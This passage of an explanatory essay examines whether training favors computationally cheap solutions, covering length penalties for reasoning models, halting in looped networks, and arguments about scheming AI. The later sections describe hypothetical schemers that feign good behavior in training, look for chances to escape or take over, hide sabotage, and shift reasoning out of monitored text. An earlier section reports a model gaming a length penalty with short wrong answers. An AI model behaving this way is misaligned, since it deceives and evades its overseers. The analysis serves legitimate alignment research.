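Small networks give a more direct comparison, because researchers know which shallower solutions are available. Singh and colleagues' two-layer transformer learned a strategy that used both layers, even though a one-layer transformer could learn a version of it. Networks that learn modular addition use hundreds of hidden units, although three would be enough. Training did not settle on the solution with fewer parts or steps in either case, even long after the network had learned the task.

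An experiment could test whether training implicitly penalizes depth by starting from a network that solves a task with more layers than necessary, where a shallower solution with the same loss and weight norm would also fit. If further training moved the computation into fewer layers, something other than learning speed would have to favor shallow solutions. Another experiment could slow down the learning of a shallow solution without changing what it computes, as Gibson and colleagues did for in-context learning. If the network then learned the deeper solution first and kept it, learning speed would explain why networks usually learn shallow solutions first.

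## What happens when training puts a price on computation?

Ordinary training gives a network no incentive to use fewer layers, but engineers can add an incentive to use less computation. The clearest examples involve reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Every token takes a full pass through the network, so longer outputs take more computation. How much the model writes depends on its weights, so training can change how much computation it uses.

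Engineers usually train these models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program checks the final result of each. Training then raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. In GRPO, a widely used version, an answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, length doesn't enter into it. A length penalty changes that:

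reward = correctness − c × tokens

Here c is the penalty per token, and the trade-off is the same as with Russell and Subramanian's fixed penalty per second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training combined a linear penalty of this kind with a setting for how much effort to use.

Suppose a model has two strategies for some type of question. A quick answer takes 200 tokens and is right 70% of the time, while careful working takes 2,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time. The average rewards are then:

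| Price per token | Quick answer | Careful working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.0002 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The quick answer gets a higher reward once c exceeds 0.25/1,800, or about 0.00014. On an easier question, where careful working adds only 2 percentage points, this threshold falls to about 0.00001. On a harder one, where careful working adds 55 points, it rises to about 0.0003. So a single value of c can favor short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones.

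Penalizing computation can also favor giving up. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token incurs a penalty of 0.0001, writing 10,000 tokens cancels the reward. When a question needs more tokens than that, the model gets the most reward by stopping immediately. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model learned to give short wrong answers because they received more reward than correct answers with a length penalty.

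A drop in accuracy may therefore mean that training worked as designed. In the table, with a computation penalty of 0.0002, a model that switches from careful working to quick answers raises its average reward from 0.55 to 0.66, even though its accuracy falls from 95% to 70%.

### How much shorter, and at what cost

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) uses a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and 1 − α · f for a correct one, where f lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the answer's length relative to other correct answers to the same question. As long as α is below 1, any correct answer earns more than any wrong one, so giving up on a question to shorten the answer never increases the reward.

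They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, for 100 steps on 3,200 math problems. With α = 0.2, the larger model's answers to competition problems shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. Compared with the same training at α = 0, which has no penalty on computation, answers were 22% shorter on competition problems and 77% shorter on grade-school problems. These figures imply that about half of the reduction on competition problems would have happened without the penalty.

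Arora and Zanette also found that a common step in GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, can cancel α, the weight on the length penalty. If all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so after the division a small α penalizes length as strongly as a large one. When they included this step, length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

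In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, with and without a length penalty. The penalty favored answers that were short relative to others in their group. Each cell gives the average token count and accuracy.

| Training | Grade-school math | Competition math (AIME 2024) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
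| Before | 1,799; 95.7% | 12,611; 64.4% | 9,250; 68.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,018; 96.1% | 8,825; 66.4% | 5,998; 70.6% |
| Length penalty | 513; 94.8% | 6,282; 54.6% | 3,967; 64.4% |

Compared with training without a penalty, the penalty halved the length of answers to the easy problems and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the competition problems, it saved a smaller share of the tokens and lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points. Wang and colleagues found the reason by tracking the training runs. At first, the shorter answers within a group were more likely to be correct, so the model could shorten its answers without losing accuracy. This advantage faded as the answers shrank, but the penalty still pushed the model to shorten them. Their alternative gives extra weight only to the shortest correct answer in each group. It reduced the average length to 5,133 tokens and raised accuracy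 to 71.7%.

In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) penalized hard problems less by making the penalty stronger on questions the model usually got right. Compared with a uniform penalty, this moved tokens from easy problems to hard ones and gave higher accuracy on the hardest.

Penalizing long responses can even improve accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with different kinds and strengths of penalty, keeping other conditions the same. Accuracy was often highest at an intermediate response length. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7% of the time with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty was right 19.5% of the time with more than 12,000. As responses got longer, the most common answer to each question was right more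 often, but individual answers varied more. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, however, did about as well without a penalty as with the best one.

NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes the usual loss of accuracy to poor optimization rather than to the length penalty itself. With several changes to the training algorithm, simply cutting off answers at a maximum length made them over 70% shorter and still gave higher accuracy than earlier methods. The accuracy lost to a given length penalty therefore depends on the rest of the training procedure.

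### Less writing or another method

A model can shorten its answer by switching to a new method or by writing more tersely, and a token count doesn't distinguish the two. For example, a model that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, which takes 99 additions, can instead multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. It can also do the same 99 additions with less commentary.

The available evidence doesn't show which of the two usually happens. *Leash* (2025) tracked phrases typical of different kinds of reasoning as a model's answers got shorter. Phrases used for summarizing and rethinking dropped sharply and then recovered slightly, while those used for planning kept declining. The model evidently cut some kinds of text more than others, but such counts don't show which mathematical method it used.

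Fewer tokens can also mean that some computation has moved elsewhere. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can replace a stretch of written reasoning with a single vector and was rewarded for correct answers that used fewer written tokens. With a billion weights, the model wrote 58.4% fewer reasoning tokens than one that wrote everything out, and its accuracy was 2.8 points lower. A small helper network still drafts each stretch before the model compresses it, so the drop in tokens overstates the drop in computation.

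Over 55 training steps in *ExpThink* (2026), the shortest correct answer found so far for each question fell from an average of about 5,500 tokens to 1,000, while the average answer only fell from 8,000 to 6,300. The drop in the shortest answers doesn't by itself show that models quickly discover much shorter solutions, because a record low can only go down as samples accumulate, even if the model doesn't change. The average shows that the model hadn't adopted those short answers as its usual ones.

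However, the effects of penalizing computation can last after the penalty is removed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, a second phase of training restored accuracy after the compression phase, and the shortest answers to easy problems stayed short.

### Length can drift without a price

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training without a length penalty shortened the average answer by about 3,250 tokens, and adding the penalty shortened it further, but by a smaller amount. Other models write longer and longer answers when trained with a reward that ignores length. These changes in length come partly from the questions, because the reward reinforces whichever length is more often correct, and partly from the arithmetic of the training algorithm.

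GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If a wrong answer has a score of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Per token, GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones and reinforces short correct answers more than long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed this division, along with the division by the spread of rewards. Answers then no longer kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, wrong answers became much shorter, and accuracy stayed about as high. They found the same division by length in five public implementations of PPO, an older algorithm.

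In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object that a longer answer also adds more tokens to the sum, so dividing by length can't by itself explain why answers grow. In their analysis of PPO, the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller for tokens further from its end. With the usual setting, the penalties add up to about 20 times the final token's penalty, however long the answer is. Averaging that total over 1,000 tokens gives a loss ten times as large as averaging it over 10,000.

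They trained a model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer received a reward of −0.5. The answers still got longer, and the loss fell as their length increased. This is good evidence that length can grow without improving the reward. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because a loss averaged over length would fall whatever made the answers longer.

Another comparison changed only the loss function. In Liu, Yin and colleagues' *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the same model wrote longer answers when trained with GRPO than with GSPO, a variant that treats each answer as a unit. GSPO discards more of the updates from wrong answers, so the push towards short correct answers dominates. Multiplying each answer's contribution by its length removed this bias. A model with 7 billion weights then averaged 3,940 tokens per answer, compared with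 2,611 under GSPO, and was more accurate. However, the reward did penalise answers close to the maximum length.

The algorithm alone doesn't determine whether answers get longer or shorter, though. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers under plain GRPO shrank almost to nothing.

Habits learned on one kind of question can also spread to another. If a model gets every answer in a group right, all the rewards are equal and GRPO's update for that question is zero. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that answers to such questions got longer anyway, apparently because rechecking habits learned on hard problems carried over. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) explains that the reward can't correct this because a group of correct answers gives no signal in favor of the shorter ones. Adding even a small length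 penalty to the reward would provide that signal.

### Networks that choose when to stop

Training can also penalize the use of layers. A looped language model passes each token through the same block of layers several times, and adaptive halting lets it stop earlier on some tokens than on others. In 2016, Alex Graves introduced a penalty on the number of steps, called the ponder cost.

Gradient descent can't adjust a whole number of loops directly. A small extra layer, the halting head, therefore gives a probability of stopping after each loop. PonderNet, a design from 2021, trains the head and the rest of the network together on

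loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_T L_T + β · D

where p_t is the probability of stopping after loop t, L_t is the prediction error at that point, and T is the maximum number of loops. D measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a fixed distribution that favors early stops, and β sets the strength of this pressure.

In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained models from scratch with up to 1.3 billion weights and eight loops. They trained some with the loss above and others with an older approach that blends the network's internal states from all the loops, weighted by p_t, and scores only the prediction from the blend. The table gives the number of loops in models with 370 million weights.

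| Training loss | Average the head predicts | Average per token | Needed by a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of all loops | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| Every loop scored, strong pressure to stop | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |

The head in the first row predicts fewer than four loops, but its tokens run nearly eight. The usual rule stops a token once its stopping probabilities add up to 90%. If a token has 18% of its probability on the last loop, it runs all eight, even if the average is below four. Stopping earlier doesn't help much, because the loss never trained the network to predict from a single loop's state. (The models in the second row stop at 30%.)

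Scoring every loop solves that problem but creates another. Each L_t counts in proportion to p_t, so if the head gives the second loop a probability of 2%, training hardly improves the predictions there. Because those predictions stay poor, training doesn't push the head to stop there more often. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the head determines both where the model exits and how much training each exit gets. With β = 0.01, tokens in Wu and colleagues' models still ran more than six loops under a very lenient stopping rule. Raising β to 0.1 made the early loops usable, so the stronger pressure changed what the network computed in its first loops as well as where it stopped.

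The head learned something about which tokens need more work. When Wu and colleagues kept the same loop counts but assigned them to tokens at random, the model lost about two-fifths of its advantage over a model that had no head and ran equally many loops. That advantage was small, about 0.02 bits per byte of text, partly because three loops were already nearly as good as eight.

When the model generated 32 texts at once, most of the speedup disappeared because each batch has to wait for its slowest token. Generation was about 1.6 times as fast as with all eight loops, compared with 2.3 times if every token had run the average number of loops.

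Ouro, a released family of looped models, is trained differently, in two stages. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), the first stage pushes the stopping probabilities towards being equal for every loop, which encourages the model to vary the number of loops more than to reduce it. The second stage freezes the network and trains only the stopping head, based on how much one more loop would improve the prediction. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) recounts that Ouro's developers found this head better than the alternatives at every compute budget on a broad knowledge test. But stopping when the internal state had nearly stopped changing came within one or two points. Wu and colleagues found that at a setting that preserved the quality of the 2.6-billion-weight Ouro model, tokens skipped about a tenth of the loops, while batches of 32 skipped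 about 1%.

### Cheaper methods that training never tries

Length penalties and halting penalties can only act on what the network already does. A loop that the head almost never selects gets almost no training, and an answer that the model never writes gets no reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues likewise point out that reinforcement learning can't reinforce correct answers if the model never produces any.

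Arora and Zanette prove that their length penalty preserves perfect accuracy, but the proof assumes that a correct answer exists for every question and that training finds the best possible probabilities for all answers. A real run uses only a sample of answers. Theirs had 100 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question, for a total of 25,600 answers. If a method needing less computation had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer, the whole run would have about a 2.5% chance of producing it at least once. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) therefore distinguishes solutions that merely have some probability from those that appear in a realistic number of samples. *Locked at the Entrance* (2026) notes that updates reinforce the successes a model samples often, so valid approaches that appear only rarely fall further behind.

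A penalty on computation works best when small savings lead step by step to the more efficient solution. A model that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 can write two additions on one line, then four, and get a slightly higher reward each time, as long as its layers can do the extra arithmetic, which a per-token penalty doesn't count. But no such sequence of savings leads to multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result, so the model has to try that formula at least once before any penalty can favor it.

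## What follows for predictions of deceptive AI?

Some researchers use claims about what training economizes on to predict how future AI systems will behave. They worry about a model that behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so serves some other goal. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, explains this with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, and others only want to keep the child happy. A third group, the schemers, want the company for their own purposes and act helpful until they control it.

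Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, also calls such models schemers. He estimates that a model trained with standard methods has about a 25% chance of being a schemer if it pursues goals coherently, understands its own training and is somewhat more capable than a human.

A schemer and an honest model can give the same outputs throughout training, and so get the same loss. Hubinger therefore treats which one training produces as a question of inductive bias. One argument for expecting a schemer is that schemers can have simpler goals, which matters only if training favors solutions with shorter descriptions. The opposing argument is that schemers have to do extra reasoning on every task, which matters only if training favors solutions that use less computation.

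### Simple goals

Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well in training, because good behavior keeps developers from changing the model and may bring it power later. An honest model needs a much more specific goal, such as following instructions truthfully. If training favors goals with short descriptions, there are many scheming goals it could produce, and the simplest of them probably has a shorter description than the goal the developers intended.

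Carlsmith doubts that the saving is large. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or 0.0001% of the model. A schemer doesn't save even that, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. The two models differ only in which concept serves as the goal, and a 50-bit label can pick out any of 2⁵⁰ concepts. If each bit takes one weight and the honest goal's label is no longer than 50 bits, the schemer saves at most 50 weights out of a trillion.

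Training can fail to find large savings in description length. Shaw and colleagues, for example, could write by hand a far shorter description than the one their optimizer found. Mingard and colleagues found that networks with random weights tend to compute functions with short descriptions, but they tested small networks on seven-bit inputs. A schemer and an honest model behave the same on the training inputs, and nobody knows how to compare the complexity of what they would do on other inputs.

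The argument that training favors schemers because their goals are simpler is separate from the argument that it favors them because there are more such goals. Suppose there are a thousand possible goals, 999 of them lead to scheming, and each takes ten bits to name. If training picked a goal at random, it would almost certainly produce a schemer, yet no schemer would have a shorter description than the honest model. Carlsmith takes a loose version of this counting argument more seriously than the simplicity argument, but the counting argument needs separate evidence that the outcomes of training are spread widely over possible goals.

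Taken literally, the argument from simplicity also implies that if the shortest possible goal were to maximize hydrogen, training should produce a model with that goal even if every training task was about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is skeptical of this, and points out that in most accounts of scheming, the model's goals are related to its training tasks. Description length alone doesn't explain why they would be related. An explanation would also need to cover how training reaches those goals.

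### Extra reasoning

The argument from speed goes back to *Open question* (Christiano, 2018), which asked whether the smallest logic circuit for a task could be a schemer. Suppose a circuit makes good predictions only after reasoning that they serve its real goal. A smaller circuit could make the same predictions without that reasoning, so the smallest one shouldn't be a schemer.

Christiano offered this as a conjecture and described an obstacle to proving it. A schemer's parts could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could turn its circuit into the smaller one. This is also a practical problem for gradient descent, because there may be a smaller honest circuit that training can't reach. Christiano also thought the question had little direct importance, because realistic learning procedures also have a strong bias towards simplicity.

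Carlsmith breaks the extra reasoning into three parts:

- The schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal.
- It has to keep checking whether it can escape or take over, and tell real opportunities from traps.
- If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught.

A deceptive model may need very little thought to decide to behave as its developers want. Sabotage takes more, because the model has to invent a cover story and keep every detail consistent with it. The model can avoid that work by waiting for an obvious opportunity, but it may do a lot of useful safety research for its developers before one arrives.

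*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) explores changing the training process to favor programs that use less computation, on the grounds that deception requires extra computation.

### Fast searches can find slow programs

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) argued that Christiano's conjecture could fail when a task is really a large family of tasks, such as sorting images into whatever categories a set of labeled examples defines. The smallest circuit for such a family may contain a learning algorithm that searches for a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) and then runs it, rather than storing a solution to each task. The search that takes the least computation settles on the policy that is easiest to find, which may not be the one that takes the least computation to run.

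Suppose one policy takes 20 bits to write and 1,000 steps to run, while another takes 40 bits and 10 steps. A search that tries programs in order of length needs about a million attempts to reach the 20-bit policy and about a trillion to reach the 40-bit one. Even if it runs each attempt for only as many steps as the target policy needs, it takes about a billion steps to find the slow policy and ten trillion to find the fast one. Pressure for speed on a whole circuit that contains such a search therefore favors short programs inside it, and the argument from simplicity applies again.

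The proof combines a set of tasks into a single task. If the smallest circuit for the set runs a deceptive policy on one of those tasks, so does the smallest circuit for the combined task. A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception or of search, so it only shows that two open problems are equivalent. It is still an assumption that the smallest circuit for some natural family of tasks would search for its policies, and that the search would find a deceptive one.

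Another commenter asked why the fastest program would search at all, when one with the right policies built in would be faster. Hubinger replied that built-in policies take up more room as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. For instance, he would be surprised if anything could find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function much faster than a method like gradient descent.

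The exchange is about the smallest circuit that exists. Training a network of fixed size doesn't minimize the number of gates, so neither answer directly predicts what gradient descent will find.

### A strong preference for speed

*Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) presents the case for and against speed priors as a dialogue. A serious objection is that a strong enough preference for speed gives a lookup table of the training data, which is useless on new inputs. A milder preference can also give a model that fails on new inputs. For example, a model might learn to predict balls bouncing in a box from data in which each ball hits only its near neighbors. Checking only for those collisions is faster than checking every pair, but the predictions fail once the balls mix.

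To avoid such results, the prior has to reward short descriptions as well. Then it is hard to know whether the honest model saves enough time to make up for a longer description.

Whether a preference for speed favors a lookup table depends on how speed is measured. For multiplication, the schoolbook method needs far fewer gates than a table, so a preference for few gates favors the schoolbook method. A preference for low depth can favor the table, because doubling the table's size adds only one level of selectors. A table with a trillion entries is about 40 levels deep, which is shallower than any method that needs a hundred steps in sequence.

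One commenter noted that a table can do worse on depth too, since a circuit can read off the last bit of a number at constant depth. Hubinger answered that he was assuming harder functions, which he thinks any realistic task would require. He considers circuit size the most promising measure because the number of gates is also a kind of description length. Nobody has shown that circuit size strikes the right balance to exclude schemers.

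Speed priors in the original sense would barely penalize a schemer. If extra reasoning makes a program run 0.1% longer, it adds log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits, on Levin's scale. Shortening the goal by one bit would offset that about 700 times over. The instructions for the extra reasoning also take up bits, perhaps more than the simpler goal saves, but then the penalty on the schemer would come almost entirely from its description length rather than its running time.

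The meaning of "speed" also shifts in the dialogue. As networks get larger, their accuracy on new inputs often drops near the size where they first fit all the training data, then rises again. If the smallest network that fits the data is also the fastest, a speed prior would select a network where accuracy is low. A commenter objected that these experiments vary the width of the network, and that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. The argument works if speed means total operations but fails if it means steps in sequence, as Hubinger acknowledges in a reply.

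### Two ways for speed to matter

Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why training might favor a property such as speed. The property may help a model earn reward, or training may favor it even among models that earn the same reward.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer's extra reasoning uses. In his example, a network with 1,000 layers can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence. A schemer that spends ten of them deciding to play along before it starts the task loses 0.1% of the computation it could have spent on earning reward. A simpler goal might save it 0.0001% of its weights, on the generous assumption that each concept takes a million weights. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra reasoning matters more than the saved weights, but he calls the calculation hazy and says both effects could easily be lost in the noise of training.

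The two percentages measure different resources, and there is no known way to convert one into the other. If the extra reasoning is penalized through reward, the penalty depends on how much worse the model does on its task. A transformer could run that reasoning in parallel, in other neurons of the same layers, without taking any steps away from the task. Those neurons would still be unavailable for other work, and training can respond to very small differences in loss. The penalty could therefore be real, but counting steps doesn't measure its size.

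Developers can also make the extra reasoning that deception requires a greater disadvantage. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, making them plan in readable text, and setting traps that take more thought to recognize. This is hard to do without making the models much less useful.

The version in which training favors speed as well as reward has less support. The experiments on network depth don't show gradient descent replacing one solution with another of equal loss because the second is shallower.

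A schemer might also avoid repeating its reasoning by storing the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights. It would then only have to look up the conclusion, although it might still have to check for opportunities to escape. Carlsmith notes that once the stored conclusion produces good behavior by itself, training might keep it and remove the goal that led to it.

### A prior or a selection pressure?

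The behavioral selection model, a framework from December 2025, gives a more general way to sort these considerations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) restates it. In this framework, a cognitive pattern is a computation inside a network that influences the network's actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it produces lead training to strengthen it.

Three kinds of pattern can do equally well. Fitness-seekers aim for reward or something close to it, such as their own influence. Schemers want influence because it helps them reach a long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happen to earn reward, such as passing the tests used in training and flattering the user. All three behave alike in training, but a schemer might later disable oversight systems, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently.

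Since rewards can't separate these patterns, the framework also needs priors, including ones for simplicity and speed. A reader of the original essay questioned whether speed is a prior, arguing that slowness can count against a pattern only by lowering its reward, which makes speed a selection pressure. The essay's author agreed about cases like length penalties, but replied that a transformer's depth limits the number of sequential steps in a forward pass whatever the reward, and that details of gradient descent might also favor shorter sequences of steps.

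A hard limit doesn't favor reasoning that finishes early, and ten steps of scheming would fit easily within a limit of 10,000 steps. Kim and Lim found that computation across many layers develops slowly. This gives some support to the author's other suggestion, but it fits a delay in learning better than a lasting preference for few steps.

The limit matters more for schemers that need long deliberation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as written reasoning, and calculates upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Longer reasoning has to pass through the text, where developers can look for it. A model might need that much reasoning to work out whether an escape route is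 a trap, but probably not to conclude that good behavior serves its goals. Penalizing written tokens discourages visible scheming, but it also rewards a model for moving its reasoning into the layers, where it is harder to monitor.

The table compares a hypothetical schemer with an honest model that does equally well on the tasks. The schemer's goal takes 50 fewer bits to describe, but its reasoning adds ten steps to a computation of 10,000 steps, and it writes 100 extra tokens.

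| What training saves | Effect on the schemer |
|---|---|
| Levin's combination of length and time | Ahead by nearly 50 bits, before counting the instructions for its extra reasoning |
| Operations per pass in a fixed network | No difference |
| Sequential steps, up to a hard limit | No difference if the reasoning fits |
| Written tokens, at a price of 0.0001 each | Behind by 0.01 in reward |
| Weight norm | Unknown |
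| Examples and gradient steps needed | Depends on what the network has already learned |

An argument can go wrong when its premise is about one measure of simplicity and its conclusion depends on another. For example, even if honesty takes fewer computational steps, the bias of networks towards simple functions doesn't prove that training will find the honest model, because that bias concerns description length. The same mistake can appear in arguments that training will produce schemers. Grokking experiments show weight decay replacing one circuit with another that needs a smaller weight norm, but they don't show that training would favor a goal that can be stated briefly.

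### When the path decides

If a schemer and an honest model use nearly the same amount of everything that training economizes on, the outcome may depend on which forms first. Hubinger describes two extremes. Under low path dependence, similar training runs reach much the same solution whatever happens early on, whereas under high path dependence they can reach very different ones. He cites grokking and the similarity between gradient descent and random sampling of weights as evidence for low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after the same further training. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

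Later experiments on small networks support both possibilities. Gibson and colleagues' networks could differ early in training depending on their random initialization, but those that generalized first often went on to memorize because memorizing gave a lower loss. If schemers and honest models earn the same reward, no such difference would push training from one to the other. Whichever solution forms first might then stay, just as the two-weight network stays wherever it first reaches the line of perfect fits.

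A schemer needs a long-term goal, an understanding of its training, and the inference that good behavior serves the goal. On an optimistic reading, these parts would resemble the bits of a parity function, which give gradient descent almost no signal until they work together. A long-term goal gives the model no reason to behave well until it understands its training, and Carlsmith points out that training penalizes such a goal whenever it reduces reward. Training might reach an honest model first, and further training would then do little to change its goal.

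On a pessimistic reading, the parts of scheming are useful separately, as in a staircase function. Knowledge of how AI training works helps a model predict text, and developers may deliberately train models to pursue long-term goals. A model whose goal is slightly wrong would then lack only the inference that scheming serves that goal, and acting on this inference would earn more reward. Carlsmith also considers whether turning a flawed model into a schemer may be the easiest way for gradient descent to improve its performance, though he questions whether gradient descent could make that change through small steps that each help. The theorems about parity and staircases cover simple functions of bits, so they don't establish how likely either path is.

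A model's goals may also change for reasons that have little to do with what training saves. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the framework leaves out the effect of an AI's reflection, which might be the main influence on its goals. Its goals could also keep changing after deployment, especially if models gain better memory or more control over their own learning.

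We don't know how far the evidence from small networks applies to deceptive AI. Researchers can write down and measure the competing solutions for modular addition, but nobody can yet do that for a schemer and an honest model with billions of weights. Large models also may not settle on one solution. Late in training, the checkpoints that Wen and colleagues tested switched back and forth between following shallow patterns and doing the real task. If goals are equally unstable, the ones a model ends up with could depend heavily on when developers stop training.
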